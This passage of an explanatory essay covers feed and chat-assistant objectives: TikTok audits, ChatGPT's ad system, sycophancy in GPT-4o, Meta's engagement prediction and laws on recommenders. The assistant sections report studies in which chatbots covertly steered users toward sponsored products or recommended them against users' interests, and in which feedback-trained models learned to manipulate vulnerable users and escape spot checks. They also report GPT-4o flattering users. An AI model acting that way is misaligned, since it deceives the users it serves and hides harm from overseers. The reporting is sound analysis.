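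The researchers could not rule out suppression on a smaller scale. If TikTok had hidden some posts criticising ICE while promoting others that supported it, the total for the keyword might not have changed. They also had no access to private messages, where users said TikTok had blocked the word "Epstein".

In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) compared the views that opposing political sides received in April 2026. They recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour, covering Trump, Israel and Palestine, and immigration enforcement, though they had too few videos on the last topic to draw conclusions. When they treated all the hourly readings as independent, they found differences between the sides that would be virtually impossible by chance. The differences disappeared when they gave each account a single value.

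The first method fails because successive readings of one video are nearly identical. About 173,000 readings on the three topics contained roughly as much information as 960 separate videos, and those came from a few dozen accounts. To demonstrate the error, Ibrahim and Girmay assigned accounts to political sides at random, so that no real difference could exist. The first method still found a significant difference 95% of the time, while the second did so about 4% of the time. The opposing sides also differed in ways that would affect their reach in any case. For example, pro-Palestinian accounts were larger and posted mostly in Arabic.

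The study rules out only fairly large differences. On Trump, the results are compatible with pro-Trump accounts outperforming anti-Trump ones in up to about 75% of pairings, where 50% would mean no difference. The view counts were also worldwide totals, so they would partly hide any suppression limited to the United States, the only country where the joint venture runs the feed.

Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos drew more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the opposing sides. Ibrahim and Girmay think this fits an enthusiastic audience better than suppression. But a recommender that rewarded engagement alone might be expected to give such videos more views, and they didn't get more. Ibrahim and Girmay accept that a platform could be demoting posts that provoke strong reactions, and view counts alone can't show whether this is happening.

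Any claim about the new owners also needs a comparison with the old ones. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with automated accounts, run while ByteDance still controlled the recommender, which found a skew toward Republican content. One of the researchers, Yasir Zaki, told PsyPost that they had documented "a pattern in outcomes, not intent". Republicans may have uploaded more videos of the kind TikTok recommends. If a future audit finds a similar skew, it will not by itself be evidence that the American investors introduced it.

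The joint venture could provide much better evidence by keeping a random group of users on the old recommender and letting outside researchers compare their feeds with those of other users. Both groups would have access to the same videos during the same news events, so any systematic difference between their feeds would have to come from the new system. To find out whether someone intended that difference, researchers would still need access to the objective, the training data and the people who chose them.

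## Chat assistants: answering systems that carry advertising

Many of the methods that feeds use to rank news came from shops and advertisers. By contrast, search engines and chat assistants began as tools for answering questions, and some of their owners later started selling ads beside the answers.

### Brin and Page's warning

Sergey Brin and Larry Page described their new search engine, Google, in a 1998 paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users. Their example was a search for "cellular phone", for which Google's top result was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that was paid to show phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

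In another of their examples, a major search engine did not return an airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive ad for that search. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary and might have lost the revenue. Advertising can therefore weaken a company's reason to improve its answers, even if no advertiser pays to change them.

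Google began selling search ads in 2000. It labelled them, kept them apart from the ordinary results, and later ranked them partly by how often people clicked on them. Keeping ads out of the results addressed the problem in the phone example but not the one in the airline example.

### How ChatGPT selects an ad

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. The test covered logged-in American adults on the free plan or on Go, the cheapest paid plan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone asking about recipes might see an ad for a grocery delivery service below the answer.

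OpenAI explained the selection system in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises how it works:

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses them to find ads that might match.
2. A language model trained for this task interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
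3. Separate checks assess whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and budget and OpenAI's policies, and remove duplicates.
4. An auction, not the language model, settles the placement and the price.
5. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
6. ChatGPT shows the ad below its reply, with a neutral introduction written by a different model.

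The ad system's models and code are separate from those that generate the answer, so if the ad system fails, the user still gets a reply on time.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls the ad auction "relevance-weighted" and says it is meant to maximise value for advertisers and users. A more relevant ad can beat one with a higher bid, as on Facebook. OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

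The first three steps closely resemble a feed's pipeline, with ads in place of posts. The main difference is that a feed has to infer what people want from their behaviour, while ChatGPT's users often explain what they are trying to do, what they can spend and what worries them. These details should make ads more useful to people shopping, but they also give the system unusually detailed information about people in difficulty.

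When OpenAI launched ads, it did not show them to users it believed to be under 18, and it kept them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. The topic restriction protects people in vulnerable moments, but it would also have kept out a health agency's vaccination ads.

### Growth and a change in what advertisers buy

ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that ads were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. ChatGPT then had tens of thousands of advertisers, ads in more than 40 countries, and more than a billion weekly users. EconoTimes reported that ads had reached 89 countries by 22 October. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported agreements with two companies whose software lets advertisers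 bid for space on many sites.

The ad system's objective also changed. In February OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat. In May it let advertisers bid for clicks, according to *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. By the end of August, most campaigns used bids for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, and OpenAI was using data from advertisers' websites to measure and improve the results. Relevance still counts in the auction, but within seven months the system was also optimising for the standard objectives of online advertising.

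That is not necessarily bad for users. A person who buys something after clicking probably found the ad more useful than one who ignored it. But optimising for sales favours conversations in which people are ready to spend, and it is unclear whether that preference will affect anything outside the ad system.

### What separating ads from answers guarantees

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles. Advertising must support the company's mission. It must not influence answers. Advertisers never see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data. Users can turn off personalisation and always have some way to avoid ads. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

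If the separation works as OpenAI describes, the model that writes an answer has no information about bids and cannot favour the highest bidder. Outside researchers could partly test this by comparing the answers that free accounts with and without ads receive to the same questions, since free users may opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. The test would miss any change OpenAI made to everybody's answers.

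Changes of that kind are harder to rule out, because ad revenue depends on much more than which ad appears:

ad revenue = conversations × share that suit an ad × ads per suitable conversation × revenue per ad

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 conversations are suitable for an ad and each of those earns two cents, for $4 in total. A new version of the assistant more often ends its replies by offering to compare products, and the number of suitable conversations rises to 250, which increases revenue by 25%, to $5. Every answer may still be accurate, and no advertiser has influenced any of them. OpenAI's fifth principle rules out optimising for time spent, but it does not cover the number of conversations, how often people return, or how many conversations turn to shopping.

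There is no public evidence that OpenAI has chosen a version of ChatGPT for this reason, but Google's history shows how the pressure can arise. Emails from 2019, released in the US government's antitrust case against Google, record a dispute between its search and advertising teams over how to increase the number of searches. Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote that his side was getting too involved with ads, and that Google could easily get more searches by making the product worse, for example by turning off spelling correction. Google says its ad systems do not affect its ordinary search results. That can be true even if the people who design those results start aiming for more searches, and so indirectly for more ad revenue.

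### The critics, OpenAI's reply and its rivals

Most critics accept that the first ads were harmless but worry about later ones. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) compares the launch with Google's introduction of ads 25 years earlier and Facebook's in 2012. He notes that OpenAI promised answers independent of advertising but, in the same announcement, reserved the right to add "formats, objectives and buying models". Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI that month, argued in the *New York Times* that the first ads would probably follow the company's principles but that the business would create strong incentives to override them.

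The changes since February support part of this argument. In a 2026 interview, *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, an OpenAI advertising executive said the company wanted ads to be "very native", including in how they fit into the course of a user's conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. Choi (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, reports that OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversation. The label is accurate, but the user is now asking questions of a system that acts for the seller. None of this breaks the promise about answers, and OpenAI had said openly that new formats would come.

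OpenAI's main reply is that ads pay for access. Most users do not subscribe, and without ads they might get a weaker model or fewer messages. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and businesses, which gives it a reason to protect its reputation. It reported in March that ads had not lowered its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads.

The argument about access is serious, since a free assistant with ads may help a poor student more than a better assistant behind a paywall. The figures on trust are less persuasive, because OpenAI has not published the measures and users can lose trust only over problems they notice.

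Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, took the opposite position in a February 2026 post, *Claude is a space to think*. It said Claude would carry no ads, not even beside the conversation. In one of the post's examples, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can look into the causes, whereas a company that sells ads also has a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. Anthropic argued that even clearly separate ads would encourage a company to maximise engagement, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also ran television commercials mocking ads in AI assistants. Altman called the commercials dishonest because they showed assistants inserting ads into their advice, which OpenAI had promised not to do.

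Anthropic's position is convenient for a company that earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, and the post left open a change of policy. A subscription business also has a reason to keep people coming back, so going without ads removes only one of the motives for maximising engagement.

*ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google said in January it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Google was already showing ads with the AI-written summaries in its search engine, so its position applied only to the Gemini app.

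### Experiments with sponsored answers

In *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its replies instead of keeping them separate, and tested it on 179 people. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and preferred replies that contained hidden ones. A company that judged such ads by user ratings would have concluded that they improved the product.

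Hidden promotion can also change what people choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people picked an e-book to receive from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a chat assistant. The researchers had chosen a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. When the search engine gave sponsored books better placement, 22% of people chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected if sponsorship made no difference. When the chat assistant tried to persuade people to pick sponsored books, 61% chose one.

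Most participants did not notice that the assistant was steering them. When the researchers told it to hide its intent, fewer than one in ten noticed the steering. Labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect.

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, the difference must come from how the assistant promoted them. People are easily talked into a free e-book, and they may resist more when they are spending their own money on a laptop or a loan. The study also doesn't establish that anyone ended up with a book they disliked. But the result for labels matters for Sponsored Agents, where the label is the user's main protection and persuasion is a legitimate part of the job.

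*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where the company deploying them would gain from a sponsored product and the user would be better off without it. Most of the models favoured the company in at least some situations. When the sponsored product cost almost twice as much as the alternative, Grok 4.1 Fast still recommended it 83% of the time. GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored options 94% of the time when the user was already trying to buy something else. The models' behaviour also varied with how much they reasoned before answering and how wealthy the user seemed.

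These were constructed situations, and newer models may behave differently. They also don't match how OpenAI runs ChatGPT, where the model writing the answer is not supposed to know about sponsors. If anything, the results support OpenAI's design, because withholding information about a sponsor is safer than giving it to a model that can't be relied on to ignore it. That protection would disappear if OpenAI or a competitor decided that ads in the answer were worth more than ads below it.

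### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

An assistant can serve its users badly even without advertising. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed bad ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Companies train assistants by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI traced the sycophancy of an updated ChatGPT partly to a new measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

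An invented example shows how that can happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals:

| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 33% (1/3) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Up to a weight of one third, training favours honesty and the feedback does no visible harm. Above that, it favours flattery.

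OpenAI's decision to release the update resembled Facebook's launch rule. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. It later called that the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

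Explicit signals such as a thumbs-up usually reflect users' considered views better than clicks do, but the thumbs-up failed here because people tend to approve of being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Every signal a company would normally collect therefore favoured the model that had given worse advice.

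Average ratings can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A spot check of typical conversations would have found nothing wrong. As with the simulated news feeds, the researchers built the vulnerability into the users, so the result doesn't show how common such manipulation is.

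### Predicting whether users will come back

Companies also measure engagement with assistants directly. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Meta developed to predict, before any user sees a change to an assistant, how the change will affect engagement. Testing a change on real users takes seven days, and Meta can run only a few such tests at a time.

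The method trains a model on records of past conversations to predict, from a conversation and the assistant's reply, whether the user will start a new session within six hours of ending the current one. Each candidate version of the assistant then answers the same 4,832 test cases, and the model scores its replies. Finally, the method converts the difference between the candidate's average score and the current version's into a predicted change in engagement.

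Li and colleagues compared the predictions with 113 results from eight later experiments, using F1, which is 100% for a method that finds every real change and raises no false alarms. The full method scored 81.1%, and the model's raw scores alone scored 34.3%. The raw scores predicted a change in the wrong direction 31 times, and the full method never did. The full method agreed best with the experiments when the versions differed in capability, and less well when they were equally capable. Versions that differ in tone, including flattery, may often be equally capable.

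Li and colleagues treat a return within six hours as a sign of engagement and do not claim that the assistant's reply caused it. A return also doesn't mean the reply helped the user. In an invented example, version A solves the user's problem in 90% of conversations and version B in 60%. Of the users whose problem is solved, 20% return within six hours about something else.

| Unsolved users who try again | Return rate, version A | Return rate, version B |
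|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 44% |
| 10% | 19% | 16% |

A worse assistant gets more return visits than a better one if most disappointed users try again, but fewer if they give up or go to a competitor. Return visits alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

Meta uses these scores to choose among saved versions of a model and to adjust the assistant's standing instructions, but not to train it. It still decides what to launch based on experiments on real users, which also measure engagement. Repeatedly keeping the version that brings people back could select for flattery or dependence, even if nobody rewarded either in training. Selection among short-sighted recommenders had a similar effect in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

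Meta could ask a sample of users the next day whether the answer had solved their problem. This would distinguish satisfied users who returned from those who returned because the first answer had failed. It would not identify cases where the assistant had wrongly told a user they were right in a quarrel, because that user would probably say yes.

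## Laws on what a feed may optimise and on reuse for a new purpose

Companies chose most of the objectives described so far without needing outside approval. Governments have long regulated what people may post and what companies may do with personal data. Since about 2022, several have also begun to regulate how feeds rank lawful content, which can mean regulating the objective itself.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

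The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks they create for elections, children and mental health, among other things, including how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Neither article prescribes what a recommender system must optimise, so a company may rank videos by viewing time if it assesses the resulting risks and takes such measures to reduce them.

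On 6 November 2026 the Commission, which enforces these duties, announced its preliminary view that TikTok had breached both. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the "For You" feed recommends. The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole" and thinks it can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials knew of no earlier enforcement action of this kind anywhere.

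Investigators spent two and a half years developing their methods. They obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said they had enough information without the exact algorithm. The investigators keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which means outside researchers can't yet check the work.

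The investigators studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos and the "SkinnyTok" trend. Officials said they were not asking TikTok to remove anything. One such video is harmless, and the alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds, which is a result of ranking. Choosing lawful videos therefore separates what the recommender does from what the videos contain. It also makes the case harder to prove, because the Commission has to show that repetition itself does harm. The audits that found little sign of YouTube drawing ordinary viewers into extremism don't settle whether repetition does harm here, because they studied politics rather than mood or body image.

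TikTok has a "dispersion" system meant to break up runs of similar videos, but the Commission found that it did not reduce repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports the Commission's explanation that the feed prioritises viewing time over a user's request to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

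Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's own 2025 risk report accepts that repeated viewing may harm people even when every video follows the rules. But TikTok gave a single rating to a whole category of "online engagement risks", medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, so readers can't tell how it rated repetition. It based the lower rating partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that stay up, so removals are no evidence that it works. TikTok also measured user controls by how many people used them, not by whether they changed the feed.

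TikTok calls the Commission's preliminary findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that users have "direct and intuitive control". TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it can issue a final decision, which may include a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's worldwide annual turnover.

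The remedy would probably make recommendations less accurate, especially for new users, because TikTok would lose the information it gets from viewing time. TikTok plays videos automatically, so it can record a viewing time for every one, whereas most people rarely press anything. It would still have likes, comments and shares, but Facebook's experience suggests that a feed built on comments has its own problems. Even so, if people press "not interested" and the feed overrides them, less accurate predictions of viewing may be acceptable.

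### The safety feature TikTok withheld

In 2021, TikTok began a test that withheld a new safety feature from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people. The feature was meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok ran the test to learn whether the feature reduced the time people spent on the app.

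One of the users in the holdout group was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes TikTok's internal review of his account, which Bloomberg had obtained. He had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, and 73% of them, about 390 a day, had themes of sadness or personal struggle. According to the review, TikTok's measures against filter bubbles had "by design" not taken effect for him.

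We can't tell from the review whether the feature would have changed what happened. If the Commission is right that dispersion works poorly, the feature might have made little difference to his feed. The decision to run the test this way is easier to judge. According to New York, TikTok measured a safety feature by how much it reduced viewing time, much as Facebook did under its launch rule. TikTok has confirmed in court that some users keep the "original experience" during tests, but denies that this makes the app less safe for them. In August 2026 two US senators asked the company why it had put minors in the group.

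### Five things a law can regulate

The TikTok case concerns the consequences of ranking. Other laws and proposals regulate different parts of a feed, so they leave different people to choose its objective.

| What the law regulates | Example | Who then chooses the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | The platform, under the Commission's review |
| Disclosure and alternatives | DSA, Articles 27 and 38; Australia's 2026 plan | The platform, and users who switch |
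| Signals | Proposed EU KIDS Act | The platform, within limits set by law |
| Personalisation | California's and New York's laws on children's feeds | The platform, but with less data on each child |
| Values | China's 2022 provisions | The state, in part |

### Disclosure and a second feed

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommendations, and why. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, which is automated analysis of a person's data to predict things like their interests. Australia's 2026 plan also relies on giving users a choice of feed.

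These rules raise few free-expression problems, because the platform can keep its preferred feed and users decide whether to leave it. They also give the state no say over what anyone sees.

Their weakness is that most people keep the default feed, as the experiment on X and the Partnership on AI's workshop both suggested. Platforms can also make switching tiresome. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to stop resetting their choice.

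Removing profiling doesn't remove the engagement objective. When European users turn off personalisation, TikTok shows them videos that are popular near them and around the world. Popularity measures engagement across all users, so a person who switches to escape videos designed to hold attention may get the ones that hold most people's attention best. The alternative feed would be more valuable if it had a different objective, such as ranking videos by what users said in surveys, but Article 38 doesn't require a different objective.

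### Limits on engagement signals for children

European rules for children go further. Article 28 of the DSA requires any platform accessible to minors to keep them safe. According to non-binding guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a platform can't escape this duty merely by banning minors in its terms. The 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, platforms should give explicit signals priority and use implicit ones only where that is in the child's best interests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute called the guidelines the first regulatory framework to distinguish the two kinds of signal.

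A committee of the European Parliament wanted a stricter rule. It called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures*. On 17 September 2026 the Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which would turn parts of the guidelines into law. Most news coverage concerned its minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account alone, but Article 10 deals with recommenders. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, sets out its requirements for users under 18:

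- The recommender must give "primary weight" to preferences that users state.
- Recommendations driven by implicit signals from a minor's behaviour must be off by default.
- The recommender may not rely on personal data from outside the service.
- It may not expose minors to suggested content that endangers them, including through repetition.
- Its evaluation metrics must cover quality, safety and mental health.

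Press accounts of the proposal differ. Martin describes a ban on relying "solely" on engagement signals. A platform could comply with that by adding one survey question to its formula. The requirements Rijo lists are much stricter, though the phrase "by default" suggests that someone could turn the implicit signals back on.

The rule on metrics may prove the most important. The other rules concern the inputs to a feed, and a company could still use an input such as stated preferences to predict which videos will keep a child watching longest. KGI had made a similar criticism of the guidelines and wanted them to require optimisation for "long-term user value", defined by the aspirations people have when they think ahead. Metrics that cover mental health would affect which changes a company launches, but only if a bad result could stop a launch.

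Someone also has to decide which signals count as explicit. People press the like button deliberately, but the Commission, in its case against TikTok, treats both liking and watching as engagement that leads users into rabbit holes. If likes counted as explicit preferences, a teenager who liked several dieting videos would be treated as having asked for more of them.

The proposal could also affect adults. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that its design rules apply unless the service has established that a user is over 18. An adult who refused an age check would get the feed meant for children. Critics quoted in LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* worry about the privacy of such checks, and the industry group CCIA Europe said the data would attract cybercriminals. LaCasse adds that Australian teenagers have found easy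 ways around their country's age limit.

In *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, a legal analysis, Dreyer sees a larger change in European law. National governments have traditionally protected children by judging individual films and programmes, which EU members kept under their own control as a matter of culture. The proposal instead regulates recommenders, notifications and default settings, almost regardless of their content. This lets the Commission rely on its powers over the internal market. It also partly answers the charge of censorship, though a rule against harmful repetition still requires somebody to decide which subjects are harmful when repeated. A feed full of football may be as repetitive as one full of dieting, and a bereaved teenager may have good reasons for watching many videos about grief.

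The Parliament and the EU's member governments have still to agree on the text.

### Values set by the state

China has regulated recommenders directly since March 2022. Its rules require companies to uphold "mainstream" values, spread "positive energy", and display approved kinds of information on front pages and trending lists. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities.

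Other articles resemble European and American rules. Companies may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction. They must let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the system has attached to them. The provisions also encourage companies to break up runs of similar content, as the Commission wants TikTok to do.

Different parties can therefore use the same classifier for sad videos to protect a depressed teenager or to hide complaints about unemployment. Whether a dispersion rule becomes a tool of political control depends on who chooses the subjects and whether anyone can challenge the choice. In the EU, a company can contest the Commission's decision in court and users can still search for the videos, which reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it.

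### American law and the First Amendment

New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds", broadly, feeds that choose items using data about the user. A platform needs a parent's consent to show one to a minor. Rijo's *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (2026) reports that TikTok lost a challenge to the California law, SB 976, by early November 2026. That law also limits minors to an hour a day by default. TikTok already had a 60-minute default, so the consent rule is the larger change.

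In September 2026 California went further and banned personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s (Stanciuc, 2026, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*). Only the state can enforce the penalties (Rijo, 2026, *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*). Like Article 38 of the DSA, these laws are limited because a platform that can't personalise may still rank videos by how long everyone else watches them.

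Companies object that choosing what to show is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court agreed that a platform makes editorial choices, much like a newspaper, when it applies its own standards to a feed. But it did not decide whether this is also true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In 2025 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, let most of SB 976 stand, partly because whether a recommender's choices are expressive depends on the facts about that recommender.

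While the question is unresolved, a company such as TikTok weakens its claim to be speaking if it says its feed only reflects what users watch, but may become more responsible for the results if it says the feed expresses its own judgement. Another appeals court reasoned this way in 2024, when it held that a law protecting platforms from liability for users' posts did not fully cover TikTok's own recommendations. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge".

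An engagement formula contains a judgement, because someone sets its weights. But that judgement is usually about how much a comment is worth to the business, and no reader could infer an opinion from it, so its claim to protection seems weaker than that of an editor's decision to put one story first. A rule against using viewing time also leaves every video available and favours no viewpoint. However, teenagers who use the feed have their own rights to receive information, and a personalised feed may be how a gay teenager in a small town finds people with similar experiences.

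Courts are also influencing feeds without any new law. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in cases about harm to young people, and the Los Angeles jury also found against YouTube. Carville and Mekelburg report that TikTok later settled in Alabama, agreeing in September to pay up to $300 million, and that Meta settled with nearly every state, agreeing to change its platforms and pay up to $18 billion. Of that sum, $5.3 billion depends on whether TikTok and Snap accept similar changes and make comparable payments.

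This condition addresses a problem that rules for a single company do not. If only one platform gives up engagement, it may lose users to those that don't, so Meta has reason to want its competitors bound by the same terms. But a settlement avoids a ruling on the constitutional question, and the public has little say in the terms. European officials told Martin that TikTok's settlement in Alabama "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

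### Purpose limitation and its gaps

All these rules apply to a feed as it is now, whatever its history. A different approach would apply rules when someone puts data, a model or an objective to a new use.

EU data protection law already restricts the reuse of personal data for a new purpose. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the principle of purpose limitation: an organisation must collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Unless the person has consented or a law permits the new use, Article 6 requires the organisation to judge compatibility by considering five factors: the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences, and any safeguards such as encryption.

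Suppose a bookshop has records of what its customers bought. Using them to recommend other books is close to the original purpose, and customers expect it. If the shop starts a news service and uses the same records to choose each customer's political stories, the new use has little connection to the original purpose. Purchases may reveal someone's religion or politics, and the choice of stories could affect how people vote. The shop would probably need consent.

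The principle has three gaps for recommenders. Companies describe their purposes so broadly that "personalising your experience" covers both shopping and news. The law applies only to personal data, which a trained model may no longer contain. The law also does not cover methods or objectives, so a limit on reusing advertising data would not have stopped Facebook from applying its advertising techniques to the News Feed.

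Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, propose to close the second gap by extending purpose limitation to AI models. In their main example, psychiatric patients volunteer recordings so that researchers can train a model to detect depression from speech. The patients would reasonably object if an insurer or employer later used the model to screen applicants. Data protection law does little to prevent this, because the insurer needs only the model, not the recordings. The patients' consent also does not protect the applicants, who contributed no training data. The proposal would require developers to specify a model's purpose, and the limit would still apply when they passed the model on.

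American regulators have occasionally acted against models because of how companies handled the training data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models trained on customers' photos because it had misled customers about how it used the technology. The order penalised deception, so a company that announced its plans in advance might have avoided it.

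The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating a change of purpose itself. Under Article 25, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes "high-risk" takes on the duties of its original provider. The high-risk list includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but not ordinary social media feeds. The European Parliament at one stage wanted to add the feeds of the largest platforms.

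The cases already described show how much each rule would miss. The table applies each rule in its simplest form.

| Case | What changed | Limit on reusing data | Limit on reusing models | Assessment at each change of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's advertising methods in the News Feed | Methods and tools moved | Mostly misses it | Misses it | Applies |
| A click predictor moved from ads to news | A trained model moved | May apply | Applies | Applies |
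| The Netflix formula in Community Notes | A formula moved | Misses it | Misses it | Applies |
| Twitter's sale to Elon Musk | A new principal | Mostly misses it | Misses it | Applies only if a new owner counts as a change |
| Vaccine ads in a system built for shops | A customer's purpose differed | Mostly misses it | Applies only if the permitted purpose is narrow | Applies if the platform offers public messages as a service |

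Limits on models also have drawbacks. General-purpose language models have no single purpose that a law could restrict them to, and some repurposing is beneficial. A strict rule would treat reusing a shoe-selling model to find people who need a vaccine the same way as reusing it to find victims for a scam, whereas an assessment could distinguish the two uses.

### What a fresh assessment would require

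The DSA already requires the largest platforms to assess risks before they introduce functions likely to have a critical effect on them. It doesn't mention a change of purpose, and a company can change what a feed is for without adding any function. An assessment designed for repurposing would need at least these steps:

1. State the new purpose and whose goals the system will now serve.
2. List the proxies carried over, with the evidence that each one worked in its old use.
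3. Check whether that evidence still holds, for example by testing whether people who click on a news story learn anything from it.
4. Identify protections that the old setting had and the new one lacks, such as refunds or customers who stop paying.
5. Run a trial that measures the new purpose directly, and decide beforehand which results would stop the launch.

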